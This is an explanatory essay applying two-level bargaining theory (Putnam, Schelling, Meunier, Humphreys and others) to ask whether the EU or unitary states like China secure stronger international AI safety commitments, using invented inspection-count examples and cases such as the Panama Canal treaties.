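# Whether Divided Blocs or Unitary States Secure Stronger International AI Safety Commitments

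## What does it mean for a divided or a unitary party to secure a strong commitment?

An international AI safety commitment is a promise that one government makes to others about dangerous AI systems, for example to test them before release, to limit how companies train them, or to allow outside checks. Some governments make such promises alone. Others negotiate through a bloc, a group of states that acts as one party, and the European Union is the leading example. In both cases, the negotiator answers to legislators, ministries, companies and, in a bloc, the member states.

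A negotiator who can promise very little is hard to pressure, because the other side can see that a bad deal would be rejected at home. But a good deal may be rejected at home too, and a government that has seen that happen once will concede less for the next promise. Whether division helps or hurts depends in large part on what "divided", "strong" and "secure" mean, and each word has several meanings.

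### Bargaining at two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of the problem in 1988. His *Diplomacy and domestic politics* treats a negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each of them finds out whether the people whose consent they need at home will accept it. This order is a simplification, since negotiators consult their own side beforehand and bargain abroad with the domestic vote in mind. The two levels are linked because both sides have to accept the identical text, so anyone who amends it at home has in effect rejected it and reopened the talks.

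Ratification here means any domestic decision, formal or informal, that an agreement needs in order to take effect. It includes a vote in the US Senate, and also the response of trade unions in an indebted country, which can wreck an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate. Ratification does not require a democracy, and in 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. An AI agreement would also need informal ratification. A ministry that runs its own data centres could stall it, as could firms that would have to open their laboratories or a public that turned against it.

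The win-set is the set of all possible agreements that would win a yes-or-no vote at home. A deal has to lie in the win-sets of both sides, so large win-sets make a deal more likely, and small ones may not overlap at all. When they do overlap, a larger win-set weakens a negotiator's bargaining position, because the other side knows the negotiator could get almost anything approved at home and so asks for more. The claim that negotiators constrained at home therefore get better terms is called the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling, and it needs testing against cases.

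Small win-sets also raise the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a negotiator breaks a promise because the deal was not approved at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to abolish it. Other governments find it hard to tell such a failure from deliberate cheating, and a government that does cheat has an incentive to blame its parliament.

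### What "divided" can mean

People may call a party fragmented because it has many veto holders (people, bodies or member states that can each block an agreement), because those veto holders want very different things, or because its negotiator has little freedom. These three features vary separately.

Much of the theory about number and distance comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose term is "veto players". In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) argued that a political system changes policy less easily the more veto players it has, the further apart they stand, and the more alike the members of each one think. He developed the argument at length in the book *Veto Players*.

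The number of members in a bloc does not by itself determine how strong a commitment the bloc can accept. Suppose that three member states, each able to block alone, differ only on how many foreign inspections a year they would allow at their data centres, and that their limits are two, five and nine. The bloc can accept at most two. Adding a fourth state with a limit of six changes nothing, but adding one with a limit of one cuts the bloc's maximum to one. On this question, a bloc that grows from twenty members to twenty-seven can accept less only if some new member is more reluctant than every existing member.

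Disagreement inside a single voting body works differently. It can widen the choice of deals under one voting rule and eliminate it under another. Putnam gives an example with two possible texts, A and B. Forty-five per cent of voters prefer A and would rather have no agreement than B, another 45 per cent prefer B and would rather have no agreement than A, and the last 10 per cent prefer B but would accept either. Under majority rule, both texts can pass with 55 per cent support, so the negotiator has two possible deals. If instead 90 per cent want A or nothing, only A can pass, so the united party is less flexible. Putnam does not apply a two-thirds rule to these numbers, but under one the divided body would reject both texts, while the united body would still pass A unanimously.

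The negotiator's freedom depends on the mandate, the instructions that member states or a legislature give. Tight instructions can rule out a deal that both governments would have approved. The negotiator can also veto a deal. In 1919, perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations. Britain and France could have tolerated those reservations, but President Wilson refused them.

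The table below is a first approximation of where three parties fall on these scales. The entries on veto holders and freedom are based on written procedure, but those on distance are rough judgements, and for China little better than a guess.

| Party | Veto holders | Distance between them | Negotiator's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Many, and more for some subjects than others | Often wide, across 27 governments | Small: member states set the mandate and approve the result |
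| United States | For a treaty, 34 senators acting together; for other forms, half of either house, or nobody in Congress | Wide whenever the two parties disagree | Large at the table, uncertain afterwards |
| China | Few | Hard to see from outside, probably narrower | Small for officials: major changes go back to the State Council |

The Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council* explains that EU member governments act through the Council, which gives the negotiator (usually the European Commission) its mandate, authorises signature and takes the final decision. The Council mostly votes by qualified majority. According to its *Qualified majority*, that normally means at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the population, and blocking takes at least four states. Some subjects, including taxation, require unanimity, so one state can block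 alone. *Ratification process*, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, distinguishes agreements within the EU's exclusive powers, which need the European Parliament's consent but no national ratification, from "mixed" agreements, which national parliaments must also ratify. In Belgium, regional parliaments may have to agree too. The number of veto holders in the EU therefore depends on the subject of the agreement.

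Neither has the United States. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present and voting for a treaty, so 34 can stop it if all hundred vote. The Senate does not ratify the treaty itself. *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Senate consents and the President then ratifies. A simple majority can attach reservations, and the Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act, in which case the treaty stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. But a president can use an executive agreement instead, which does not go to the Senate as a treaty, as the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* notes. Most executive agreements rest on a simple majority in both houses, which Congress has often given years in advance, and a few rest on the President's authority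 alone. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) finds that agreements with no legal force are increasingly overshadowing both treaties and executive agreements. To some extent, then, an American president chooses how many veto holders to face.

China's written procedure has few veto holders. Under the *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes, the State Council (the central government) approves the Chinese draft, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. Regulations in force since January 2023 add that treaties touching vital national interests go to the Communist Party's Central Committee before conclusion, and that local governments cannot make treaties without special authority, as the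 People's Daily's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022) reported. Even with few veto holders, China's negotiators have little room to change the draft, because any major change goes back to the State Council.

Bargaining theorists call a state unitary if it decides as if it had a single will, whereas constitutional lawyers use the word for any state that is not federal. The bargaining theorists' unitary state is an idealisation. Putnam thought that "the state" should take a plural verb, and how far Washington or Beijing acts as a single decision-maker is an empirical question.

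### What makes a commitment strong

Strength has four parts: depth, bindingness, verification and durability. The AI examples here are invented.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) measures the depth of a treaty by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A government that promises safety tests its companies already run has made a shallow commitment, while one that promises to halt every training run above a fixed size until inspectors have cleared it has made a deep one. A good record of compliance may mean only that governments picked easy promises.

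The same authors use a model to show why deep agreements are hard to sustain. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to equal cuts, and either can cheat. As the cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent. Even if retaliation never ends, the deepest cut that holds is 37.19 per cent (with future gains discounted at 5 per cent a period). The exact figures are specific to the model, but the pattern is relevant to AI because a government that asks for a deep limit on training also has to say what will happen to those who break it.

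Bindingness is whether the promise creates a legal obligation. It is weak when governments declare at a summit that they intend to share their findings on dangerous models. It is strong when a treaty requires them to share those findings and provides a tribunal for disputes. Under international law, an executive agreement binds the United States as fully as a treaty approved by the Senate, so the American labels don't show how binding a promise is.

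Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Weak verification has each government report on itself once a year, while strong verification lets foreign inspectors enter a data centre at short notice and count the chips. Scholars who disagree about punishment tend to agree that verification matters. Downs and colleagues think that deeper agreements need more enforcement, and states can't punish a breach they haven't noticed. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, whose school Downs and colleagues criticise, doubt that punishment does much good but value openness, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less from cheating.

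A commitment is durable if the parties ratify the agreement and then keep it. A ratified limit on training runs that outlasts two changes of government is stronger than a president's pledge that a successor can drop in the first week. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko followed 7,966 American agreements reported between 1982 and 2012. He estimates that a typical agreement has a 15% chance of breaking down within the period if it is a Senate treaty, and a 50% chance if it is an executive agreement. His explanation is that a president who takes the harder route of seeking Senate approval signals serious intent, and that partners can rely on the promise more.

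Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, replied that many agreements end because the parties meant them to. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 had a limited term and governments renegotiated it several times, yet she argues that it changed behaviour more than the open-ended convention against racial discrimination, which is so vague that it required little of the United States. She also found, in a sample of 76 agreements with American participation, that executive agreements have fixed terms far more often than treaties do. This objection is serious because Nyarko's method treats an agreement that expired as planned as a breakdown, so the gap between 0.15 and 0.5 probably overstates the advantage of treaties, by an amount that nobody has measured. It is safer to judge durability against the term the parties intended, and to assess depth separately.

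### Two meanings of "secure"

Securing a commitment can mean winning one from another party, for example if China admitted inspectors because the EU asked. It can also mean making one that others can rely on, for example if the EU admitted inspectors and continued to do so after its next elections. One treaty may contain both kinds of commitment, and division within a party may affect the two differently.

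By Putnam's account, the Americans at the 1978 Bonn economic summit worked to convince the Germans and the Japanese that domestic politics left President Carter little room on energy, which limited what they could ask of him. The Americans also had to show that he could keep his promise to end price controls on American oil. He decided in April 1979 to end them.

Veto holders also have opposing effects on reliability. Each one adds a chance that ratification will fail, but can protect the agreement afterwards if withdrawal also requires its consent. China's treaty law applies broadly the same procedure to withdrawing from a treaty as to concluding one, so the few bodies that can quickly commit China to a treaty can also quickly withdraw it.

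Differences in size make it hard to compare blocs with unitary states. The Council of the EU holds that member states gain negotiating power by acting as one. No doubt they do, but this compares a market of 27 countries with a market of one. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries to drive harder bargains because most of their citizens lose less when talks fail, and this would be as true of a large country under a single ruler as of a large federation. The fair comparison for the EU is therefore not Luxembourg or China but an imaginary EU with the same people, firms, wealth and computing power under one government. Since that EU cannot be observed, the nearest substitute is to compare how a single party negotiates under different rules, such as the EU with and without unanimity, or an American president with and without the need for Senate consent. Even this is imperfect, because governments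 tend to keep the strictest rules for the subjects they guard most closely.

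## Can division at home make a negotiator stronger?

Schelling's case for the conjecture, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), starts with a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he just says he will go no higher, the seller has little reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

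Schelling applied the same reasoning to governments, and repeated it in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. If American negotiators are free to make any deal, their partners may believe that the Americans would rather concede than let the talks fail. But if Congress has set limits by law and will not meet again in time to change them, the partners face a position that the negotiators cannot soften.

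The tactic fails if the seller does not see and understand the commitment, and the buyer has then given up his flexibility for nothing. The seller could also offer the person who took the bet a small sum to release the buyer. Diplomats attempt something similar when they lobby another country's legislators, as Japanese officials did in Congress in one of Putnam's examples. If both sides commit at once, they may end up with incompatible positions.

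A unitary state can use the tactic too, though probably less well. Schelling also describes a buyer's agent whose board has authorised up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Chinese officials who must refer major changes to the State Council are in a similar position, but the State Council does not have to wait months to reply. The EU's 27 governments would probably need longer to agree on a new mandate, so their negotiator can more plausibly say the old one is final. Putnam thinks diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship find it harder than those from a democracy to convince others that pressure at home rules out a bad deal.

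### Putnam's diagram with numbers

Putnam drew the conjecture as a line, with two parties that prefer opposite ends. Each has a minimum, the worst deal that its ratifiers (the people whose approval it needs) would accept, and any deal between the two minimums is possible. If one party raises its minimum, for example by requiring a larger majority, the deals it likes least are no longer possible. If it raises its minimum beyond what the other party can accept, no deal is possible.

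Suppose A and B are negotiating how many foreign inspections a year each will allow at its large data centres. A wants many and B wants few. A's ratifiers would approve 6 or more, and B's would approve up to 14. Assume the negotiators always settle at the midpoint of the range that both sides would ratify, which is 10. If A's legislature then passes a law against accepting fewer than 10, the range shrinks to 10 to 14 and the midpoint rises to 12. By limiting its own negotiator, A has won two more inspections a year. But if the legislature had insisted on at least 16, there would be no agreement and no inspections.

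The result depends on the assumption that the two sides settle at the midpoint. One justification for this comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose bargaining solution picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If A's gain is the number of inspections above 6 and B's is the number below 14, the product is 4 × 4 = 16 at 10 inspections and 15 at 9 or 11. After the new law, the solution depends on how A's negotiator values the deals. If she now regards 10 inspections as no better than failure, the product is largest at 12. If she values every deal as she did before and the law only forbids those below 10, the product is still largest at 10, so the law gains A nothing.

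| Fewest inspections A's ratifiers accept | Deals both sides would ratify | Result if negotiators split the remaining range | Result if ratifiers only rule deals out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 14 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 to 14 | 12 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 to 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 16 | None | No deal | No deal |

The right-hand column is closer to the usual theory. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that in most earlier models, a ratifier matters only if she would reject the deal the negotiators would otherwise have made. A legislature that would have approved that deal anyway may therefore add nothing to its negotiator's strength. Butler (2004) argues in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table* that an influential model using Nash's solution leaves out some of the compromise one should expect. Neither objection refutes the conjecture.

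### Sixty-seven senators

Putnam's main example of the tactic is the talks over the Panama Canal, which the United States had built and still controlled. After riots in which more than 20 Panamanians died, Panama broke off diplomatic relations and demanded a new treaty, according to the diplomatic history archive ADST. The two governments produced one in 1967, but Panama did not ratify it. When they tried again in 1977, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. President Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten ratification.

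The risk of rejection was real. The Senate approved the Panama Canal Treaty on 18 April 1978 by 68 votes to 32 (Carter, 1978, *Remarks on Senate Ratification of the Panama Canal Treaty*), and two changed votes would have defeated it. According to Putnam, the White House had offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements.

Senators also won terms of their own. On 16 March they voted 75 to 23 to add a condition to their approval of a companion treaty on the canal's neutrality. Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 700* (1978) records that the condition gave both countries the right to take military or other action to reopen the canal if it closed. Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 752* (1978) records that a month later senators voted 73 to 27 to add a reservation to the main treaty, under which the United States would claim no right to intervene in Panama's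 internal affairs. In the meantime, as the State Department's Office of the Historian has documented, American diplomats had to deal with Torrijos's frustration.

It is hard to say how much the tactic gained, because nobody knows what Torrijos would have got from a president who did not need the Senate. The Heritage Foundation's *Panama* noted before the vote that the treaties also had to pass a referendum in Panama, so Torrijos faced a domestic constraint too. And the United States was defending an arrangement it already had, so senators had less to lose by refusing than legislators who want a rule changed would.

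The tactic should also work best on an issue like the canal. Putnam calls a conflict homogeneous if everyone on one side wants more of the same thing and they disagree only about how much to risk ending up with no agreement. Hardly any American senator would have complained that the treaty gave Panama too little. The American negotiator could therefore cite the hawks at home, and every concession he won made ratification easier. In a heterogeneous conflict, people at home want different things, and a concession that wins some votes loses others. Some Americans opposed the Versailles Treaty because it was too harsh on Germany and others because it was too lenient, so President Wilson could not have satisfied both groups by bargaining harder.

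An AI agreement could be either kind. Legislators may want as many inspections of another country's data centres as possible. But if the same rules apply to laboratories at home, companies may want fewer inspections and safety advocates more. The foreign government would then have potential allies inside the country it is bargaining with, and "my legislature would never accept that" would be a weaker threat.

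### When both sides are constrained

The seller in Schelling's example has made no bet, but governments usually negotiate with governments that have ratifiers of their own. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models negotiations in which both sides need domestic approval. When one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the first does better than if neither were constrained, and the second does worse. This supports the conjecture, but only for a party whose ratifiers are clearly harder to satisfy than the other side's.

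In the inspection example, suppose A's legislature demands at least 10 inspections and B's demands at most 10. The only possible deal is 10, the number the parties would have agreed on without either law, and a stricter demand from either legislature would end the talks. Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, also found that constraints on both sides lead to fairly equal outcomes. If two blocs both negotiate under unanimity, neither should therefore expect to gain much from that rule at the other's expense.

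Tarar's results change when the parties do not know each other's limits. The outcome can be the opposite of what Schelling predicted, or agreement can take so long that both parties end up worse off than if neither had a constraint. For example, if B cannot tell whether A's legislature really insists on 10 or only says so, B may hold out to see whether A gives way. If the limit is real, A cannot give way, and both lose the benefit of inspections while they wait. Tarar finds that in some cases a high constraint is still an advantage under uncertainty, as Schelling conjectured.

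Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, finds that if the uncertainty is only between the two countries, domestic constraints may or may not add bargaining power, but they do not make ratification difficult. If information is incomplete inside a country, ratification may fail. Even so, a constrained negotiator may do better on average than an unconstrained one, because better terms can outweigh the risk of failed ratification.

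The effect also depends on whose gains the negotiator cares about. Tarar's *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining* (2005) compares a nationally elected president with a leader whose voters differ from those of the ratifying legislators, as can happen in a coalition government. The president gains from being constrained, but the coalition leader loses if the constraint comes from other people's voters. As an invented example, suppose a country's share of a deal is 50, with 40 going to the prime minister's voters and 10 to a coalition partner's. If the partner refuses any deal that gives its voters less than 25, and the foreign side adds 5, the country gets 55 but the prime minister's voters get only 30. A president would count this as a gain of 5, and the prime minister would count it as a loss of 10. Similarly, a member state that blocks an agreement until it gets a concession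 may increase the bloc's total but leave the other members with less.

A reputation for toughness can also hurt a leader. According to *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), hawks have a bargaining advantage, but if voters look ahead when choosing between candidates, that advantage can lead hawks to reject deals that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, hawks accept worse terms than doves would.

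### Ratifiers who hold out

Negotiators often return to the table after a deal is rejected, so a ratifier may refuse an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. Humphreys built his own model around this possibility, whereas most of the models he reviews assume that ratifiers compare the deal in front of them with no deal at all.

Humphreys's model has two negotiators and one ratifier. The negotiators take turns making offers. If one accepts the other's offer, it goes to the ratifier, and if she approves, it takes effect and the talks end. If the negotiator or the ratifier refuses, the status quo continues for another round before the next offer. Humphreys assumes that all three prefer any possible deal to permanent failure, and would rather have a given deal sooner than later. Under the older approach, such a ratifier would be irrelevant because she would approve any deal.

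In Humphreys' model, a domestic ratifier can greatly affect the outcome. Suppose she would rather wait a round for her own negotiator's offer than accept the foreign negotiator's offer now. The foreign negotiator then has to improve his offer to win her approval. Under fairly general conditions, her own negotiator does better than he would without her, whichever side makes the offer, and the foreign negotiator does worse. The more patient she is, the larger the effect.

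Humphreys' formulas for dividing a dollar give an idea of the effect's size. Suppose both negotiators value a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today. Without a ratifier, a foreign negotiator who makes the first offer gives the home side 47 cents. If the home side adds a ratifier who receives a tiny part of its share and values the same dollar at 99 cents, the foreign negotiator has to offer 91 cents. Otherwise the ratifier will refuse and wait for the next proposal, in which the home side would keep 92 cents. The home negotiator would have settled for far less, but the foreign negotiator is in effect bargaining with the ratifier. A real legislature is unlikely to gain its country 44 cents on the dollar, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

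There are exceptions. If the ratifier gets no part of the dollar, she gains nothing by waiting and does not affect the bargain. If the negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide, a ratifier can leave both negotiators worse off. In Humphreys' example, their payoffs fall from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7. The ratifier cares about an issue on which the negotiators already agree, and the least damaging way to win her approval is to concede on that issue, which still hurts both of them.

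Division at home strengthens a negotiator most when it concerns the issue the two sides dispute. If A and B disagree about the number of inspections but both want to keep the inspectors' reports secret, legislators in A who want more inspections than A's negotiator does will strengthen her. Legislators who mainly want the reports published will not, because B can win their votes by agreeing to publish, without accepting more inspections.

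Humphreys also reinterprets Mo's 1994 model, in which a domestic player with a veto can harm its own side by demanding more. In that model, the players who approve a deal may later become its proposers. Humphreys shows that if approvers can never become proposers, Mo's constraints have no effect, because each player cares only about its own share.

Whether Humphreys' result applies to AI depends on what legislators expect after a refusal. If they believe their country would do well without an AI agreement, the model does not describe them. The model also assumes that talks continue, but reaching a new agreement can take years. Panama's failed 1967 treaty was not replaced until ten years later.

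### Votes that the other side has to win

Legislators have different interests, so a foreign government can look for the majority that would accept the smallest concessions. Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, model two groups that divide a fixed surplus, each with its own rule for how many members must approve. They find that a group gets a larger total share when it requires a larger majority.

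The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* illustrates this with a treaty between the United States and Canada. If a simple majority of the Senate were enough, Canada could propose a deal that was good for just 26 of the 50 states. The Senate requires two-thirds, so the deal has to attract 34 states, and the United States as a whole therefore gets more.

Leaving the talks to a committee has the opposite effect. Members outside the committee know they cannot shape the proposals, so they accept less, and the whole group's share falls. Sethi and Yoo's example is the 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico. The United States obtained more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and let Mexico have more from the Colorado River, which mostly supplied Californian farmers. Tom Connally, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at the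 time, was from Texas. The two-thirds rule, which meant the treaty needed the votes of 64 of 96 senators, limited how far Mexico could play the states off against each other.

These results suggest that a bloc gets more under unanimity than under a qualified majority, and that adding members doesn't change its total. An earlier version by Sethi and Yoo found that smaller groups get more, which would give dictatorships a built-in advantage over democracies. Group size has no effect on a group's total in the published version, so the claim about dictatorships depends on modelling choices that the researchers later changed.

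These findings seem to conflict with Humphreys' result that ratifiers are irrelevant when everyone cares only about their own share. The difference seems to be that Sethi and Yoo let a group's members influence its proposals, while Humphreys' ratifier can only approve or refuse. National governments in a bloc both write the mandate and approve the result, so they are closer to the members in Sethi and Yoo's model. But that model takes the surplus as fixed, so it is a poor guide to how many agreements a stricter rule would prevent.

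### Promises that fail at home

On 1 March 2003, the Turkish parliament rejected an agreement that would have let 62,000 American troops deploy through south-eastern Turkey and open a northern front against Iraq. Three weeks earlier, it had allowed American advance teams to modernise Turkish ports and airports, which both governments took as a good sign. Ships carrying 35,000 soldiers were already waiting off the coast, and the United States had to change its war plans at the last minute. Kibris (2010), in *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure*, uses the case to ask how a government can misjudge its own parliament so badly.

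Such surprises are not rare. In 1986, the Danish prime minister Poul Schlüter did not expect his parliament to reject the Single European Act, a treaty reforming the European Community. When it did, he called a referendum to save his minority government. Kibris quotes the researcher Peter Evans, who reviewed a set of negotiations in 1993 and found no evidence that negotiators judged their own domestic politics much better than the other side's.

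Asking legislators beforehand what they would accept may not help a negotiator, as Kibris's model shows. Suppose A's negotiator thinks her legislature's minimum is either 8 inspections or 12, with equal odds. If she signs at 10, she has an even chance of defeat. Legislators whose true minimum is 8 would still prefer 12, so they have a reason to claim they need 12. She would then hear the same answer in either case and learn nothing. Kibris proves this only under certain assumptions, and the model does not imply that every such deal will fail. Iida's 1996 model similarly shows that polling legislators before the talks, or leaving renegotiation open, can lead them to vote strategically and make the constraint tighter.

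Kibris also finds that a legislature more hawkish than its executive prefers a risk-averse executive, because a cautious executive brings home a deal that the legislature is likely to approve. In ordinary bargaining, by contrast, a cautious negotiator gets worse terms.

Fear of such failures also affects what the other side will offer. Suppose B must spend 6 units preparing its data centres before A's legislature votes, and will gain 10 if A ratifies. If ratification is certain, B expects a net gain of 4. If the chance is one in two, B expects to receive only 5 after spending 6, so it will refuse unless A adds something worth at least 1 in advance. B breaks even at a 60 per cent chance of ratification. Putnam notes that B also has a reason to exaggerate its doubts, since A will offer more to a partner who seems worried.

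Putnam gives an example from 1985 to 1987, when Western governments were trying to coordinate their economic policies. The Germans feared that the Reagan administration could not deliver any cut it promised in the American budget deficit, however sincere the president was. He describes this as a key obstacle to an agreement. The domestic constraint did not win the Americans better terms, because the Germans doubted that the administration could keep its promises.

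In trade, Congress had created the same doubt by refusing to abolish the American Selling Price. A 1974 law therefore guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on each finished trade agreement, so Congress could still reject a deal but could no longer change individual clauses. To keep the support of interest groups, Congress also set up committees through which they could follow the talks and see what the country would have to give up to meet their demands.

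According to Putnam, a negotiator is in the best position when the proposed deal is certain to pass at home and a slightly worse one is almost certain to fail. Carter tried to give that impression of his oil promise at the 1978 Bonn summit. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn beforehand, and later explained his political problems to the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, in a long private conversation. Carter persuaded Schmidt that ending oil price controls at once was politically impossible, but that he could do it by 1981.

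## Does division help the side that wants stronger rules?

The legislature that strengthened A's negotiator in the inspection example wanted more inspections than she would have settled for, but many veto holders want fewer. Suppose again that A's ratifiers would approve 6 or more inspections a year, B's would approve up to 14, and the negotiators split the difference at 10. Now give A another veto holder, a ministry that runs its own data centres and refuses to admit foreign inspectors more than 8 times a year. Both sides would now ratify only 6 to 8 inspections, so the midpoint falls to 7. If the ministry's veto only rules out deals above 8, without changing how the negotiators value the remaining deals, they settle on 8.

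The legislature and the ministry both shrink A's win-set, but the legislature gets A two more inspections and the ministry leaves it with three fewer. Humphreys points out that a small win-set may exclude good deals as well as bad ones. Mayer (1992), in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, criticises Putnam for considering only the size of the win-set and not its location. He also doubts that large win-sets always make agreement easier. When many deals are possible, each party may hold out for the one it likes best, but the parties may settle quickly when few deals are possible and both know which.

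If the ministry belonged to B, the possible deals would still run from 6 to 8 and the result would still be 7, but this time B would have gained. B is the defending side, which wants to keep the existing rules, and A is the demanding side, which wants to change them. A veto holder who likes the existing rules helps the defending side and hurts the demanding side.

### How the EU's voting rules affect its bargaining power

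The political scientist Sophie Meunier modelled this asymmetry for the EU's trade negotiations in *What Single Voice?* (2000). She defines bargaining power as the ability to get as much as possible from an opponent while conceding as little as possible. Because member governments disagree about what the EU should want, she judges the EU to be weaker the better its opponent does.

She first places the member governments on a line according to how far each wants to move from the existing rules. Suppose a bloc of five states is negotiating an agreement on inspections. There are none at present, and its members would ideally like 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 a year. Under unanimity the most reluctant member again sets the limit, so the bloc's position is 3. If four votes are enough, the other members can outvote that state, and the position moves to 5.

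Meunier then adds an opponent that wants 14 inspections, which makes the bloc the defending side. Using Nash's bargaining solution, she finds that the talks end at the position of whichever party wants less change. If each side's loss grows in proportion to the distance from its preferred number, a bloc that wants 3 inspections gains 3 over the present from a deal at 3 and 2 from a deal at 4. The opponent gains 3 and 4 from the same deals. The product of the gains is 9 at 3 inspections and 8 at 4, so the two sides settle at 3. Under the four-vote rule they settle at 5, so unanimity makes a defending bloc a tougher bargainer.

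If the opponent would ideally have only 2 inspections, the bloc is the demanding side, and the result is 2 whether the bloc's position is 3 or 5. This result depends on how each side's losses grow as the outcome moves away from its ideal. If losses grow with the square of the distance, the same method gives a defending bloc about 3.9 inspections under unanimity and 6.3 under the four-vote rule. A demanding bloc gets about 2.3 under unanimity and 2.5 under the four-vote rule. Unanimity therefore still helps the defending bloc but slightly hurts the demanding one.

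The negotiator's freedom also matters. It depends on how loose the instructions are, how closely member governments follow the talks, and how surely they will approve the result. Tight control helps a defending EU, because the opponent can see that the offer is final. It harms a demanding EU, because the member closest to the opponent's view ends up controlling the negotiator. More freedom makes an agreement likelier in both situations. Governments that keep a veto usually keep their negotiator under tight control too, so Meunier combines the two features in her main results:

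| EU's internal rules | EU defends the existing rules | EU demands a change |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, little freedom for the negotiator | High bargaining power. Agreement is unlikely, and the result is what the most reluctant member prefers. | No bargaining power. Talks are unlikely to start, because one member can have the demand dropped. |
| Qualified majority, some freedom for the negotiator | Some bargaining power, though limited. Agreement is likely, and the result is what the pivotal member prefers. | No bargaining power. Talks are likely, but the result is what the opponent prefers. |

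Under unanimity, an opponent can stop a demand by winning over just one member. Meunier calls this tactic "divide and rule" and mentions a large public purchase or a concession on defence as possible inducements. Majority voting makes the tactic much harder.

Extra veto holders hurt a bloc that is demanding stronger rules mainly by making it more likely that the opponent can win one over. Suppose the opponent has a 5 per cent chance of being able to win over each member, independent of the others. The chance that it can win over at least one is 14 per cent if three members hold vetoes and 75 per cent if 27 do. Under the EU's qualified majority, the chance that it can win over the four states needed to block is only about 4 per cent, and less in practice because those states also need enough population. A large bloc that is resisting demands benefits from its size, because it probably includes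 some government that will concede almost nothing.

On this model, a bloc that resisted AI safety rules under unanimity would accept only what its most reluctant member could tolerate. Meunier would count that as strong bargaining, but the commitment would be shallow. A bloc that demanded rules would get no more than the other side already preferred, and under unanimity it might never make the demand. Meunier's trade cases can't test this last prediction because none has the EU making demands under unanimity. She expected to find no such cases, since one member can block a demand before talks begin.

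### Three assumptions

Meunier treats the opponent as a unitary state, so she writes only of the EU's "potential" bargaining power. Against the United States, a bloc that wants stronger rules could do even worse than she predicts. If the president would ideally accept 2 inspections and the last senator whose vote is needed would accept only 1, the result moves towards 1. When the United States wants stronger rules, its own veto holders may block the demand before the bloc has to resist it. China has few formal veto holders, so Meunier's assumption probably fits talks with Beijing better.

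The model fits worst when many governments are negotiating and there is no single opponent. Rhinard and Kaeding (2005), in *The International Bargaining Power of the European Union in 'Mixed' Competence Negotiations*, tested it on the Cartagena Protocol, a global agreement of 2000 on the safety of genetically modified organisms. Commission officials and national representatives spoke jointly for the EU in those talks. The model explained some outcomes but predicted that the EU would have no bargaining power, whereas the EU bargained hard and achieved almost all its aims. The published version by Kaeding and Rhinard (2006) reports the same failure and looks for the cause in the difference between talks the Commission conducts alone and those it shares with member states. Another possible cause is that the EU could build a coalition with other governments, which a two-party model leaves out.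 This is only one case of a demanding EU succeeding with divided authority.

Meunier also assumes that everyone can roughly observe what each member state wants from parliamentary debates, the press, opinion polls and conversations with officials. This is plausible for the EU. Hugo Paemen, its chief negotiator in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, complained that he could not hide the EU's bottom line because member governments revealed their positions in Council meetings.

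Other governments' politics are harder to judge. According to Putnam, the negotiators at the 1978 Bonn summit were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries. Tarar's models with uncertainty suggest that unanimity is worth less to a defending bloc if the opponent can't tell where the bloc's most reluctant member stands. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations*, by Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), allows for some incomplete information but still credits the EU's frequent successes against the United States to its institutions.

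Some secrecy may even help a divided party. In experiments that Mayer ran with David Lax, the other side could not see the divided party's internal negotiation. He suspects that the divided party would have made less use of its differences if the other side had been able to watch. Schelling's buyer, however, needs the seller to see his bet. The two ideas are compatible if a negotiator reveals the limit but hides the argument that produced it.

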